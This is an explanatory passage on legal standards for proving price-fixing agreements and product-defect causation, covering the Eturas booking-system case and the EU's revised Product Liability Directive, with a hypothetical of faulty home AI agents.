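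The court held that a complaint must contain enough facts, taken as true, to suggest an agreement. It doesn't have to show that an agreement is probable, but parallel conduct alone is not enough, because independent decisions could explain it just as well. Each telephone company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, and each might have preferred to stay in its old territory.

This test comes before discovery, the stage at which defendants must hand over internal records. Claimants may therefore have little more than public traces with which to meet it. The court accepted this because discovery is so expensive that defendants might settle even weak claims to avoid it.

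In a footnote, the court cited examples of parallel conduct that would be enough. One was behaviour that probably wouldn't result from chance, "independent responses to common stimuli", or interdependence without an advance understanding. Statistics can help with the first two alternatives. A corrected p-value makes chance unlikely, and an outage at one seller can help rule out a common cost. But interdependence is itself a form of influence. Proof that B's agent follows A's could even help the defendants, by offering a lawful explanation for their matching prices. Statistics can't replace facts that point to an agreement. (The FTC's claim about Project Nessie avoids this obstacle because it doesn't depend on one.)

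Price-fixing claims can fail at the pleading stage. Law360's *Concrete Giants Duck Price-Fixing MDL Again, For Good* reports that a federal judge in New York permanently dismissed claims against three makers of concrete additives because the buyers had not adequately alleged a conspiracy or synchronized price increases in the United States.

California has made such claims easier to start under its own antitrust law. According to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026), complaints under that law no longer need to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action, though it is an open question whether this applies in federal court. Claimants must still prove a conspiracy later in the case.

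### A message in a shared booking system

The EU Court of Justice's 2016 *Eturas* ruling, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, dealt with a case in which there was no record of whether the recipients had read a message. Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a common booking system, E-TURAS. On 27 August 2009, its administrator used the system's internal mailbox to tell agencies that it would cap online discounts at 3% from 2 p.m. that day. The system then applied the cap automatically, although agencies could still give larger discounts by taking extra steps. Lithuania's competition authority found that 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice, meaning coordination that may fall short of a formal agreement. Some of them said they had never read the message.

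The court held that, under the presumption of innocence, a judge cannot infer that an agency ought to have known the message's content merely because the message was sent. A judge may presume knowledge if "other objective and consistent indicia" support it, but the agency must be able to rebut this, for example by proving that it never opened the relevant section.

Once an authority has established that an agency knew of the message, the court's rules allow a court to presume that the agency took part, unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the practice or produced other evidence against this, such as regularly giving discounts above the cap. Under EU law, companies that coordinate and stay in the market are also presumed to take account of what they have learned from each other, so the authority doesn't have to prove separately that the information affected each company's prices.

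When the case returned to Lithuania, the Supreme Administrative Court upheld liability only for agencies that knew of the cap and didn't oppose it (Lawrance and Linsner, 2017, *Eturas*). It cleared agencies that had objected and those for which there wasn't enough evidence that they knew. Some agencies had admitted knowing, so the case leaves it unclear how much circumstantial evidence would be enough to prove knowledge without an admission.

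The fall in discounts at two o'clock was poor evidence of knowledge, because the system would have lowered them whether or not anyone had read the message. Changes that an agency made itself would be better evidence. After the message, eight agencies' websites advertised a 3% discount, which would suggest knowledge if the agencies had written the advertisements themselves. Statistics could also support a rebuttal by showing that an agency regularly exceeded the cap. But a finding that, say, 90% of agencies open their messages can't replace evidence about a particular agency, because it doesn't show whether that agency opened the message.

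### The EU's presumption of a causal link

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, goes further and lets courts presume causation itself. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 set this date, so older summaries may give 9 December.)

Suppose a battery agent and a heating agent from different companies share a home's database. The battery agent stores a wrong temperature, the heating agent turns the heating off, and a pipe freezes and bursts. Under Article 10, the family would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. There are two ways for a court to presume the link:

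- The family has established that the product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- Despite disclosure of evidence, the family faces excessive difficulty in proving the link, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the link is likely.

In the second situation, the court can also presume the defect if the family faces the same difficulty and shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. Under recital 48 of the Directive, claimants don't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show excessive difficulty, according to the legal information service DataGuidance.

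Repeated tests could show how often a wrong stored temperature makes this heating agent shut down, which would help establish that the link is likely. Group statistics may also help prove the defect. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling in which the EU Court of Justice allowed courts to treat pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate as defective, without proof that the particular device was faulty. But the family would still have to prove that it suffered damage. The manufacturer could also counter the statistics with a reliable read record showing that the heating agent never fetched the wrong value.

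Article 9 may help the family obtain that record. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If it fails to, the court presumes the product is defective. The disclosure duty doesn't help if nobody logged what the agent read.

The Directive would not help the customer who overpaid for a kettle, because a higher price alone is not a kind of harm it covers. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes.
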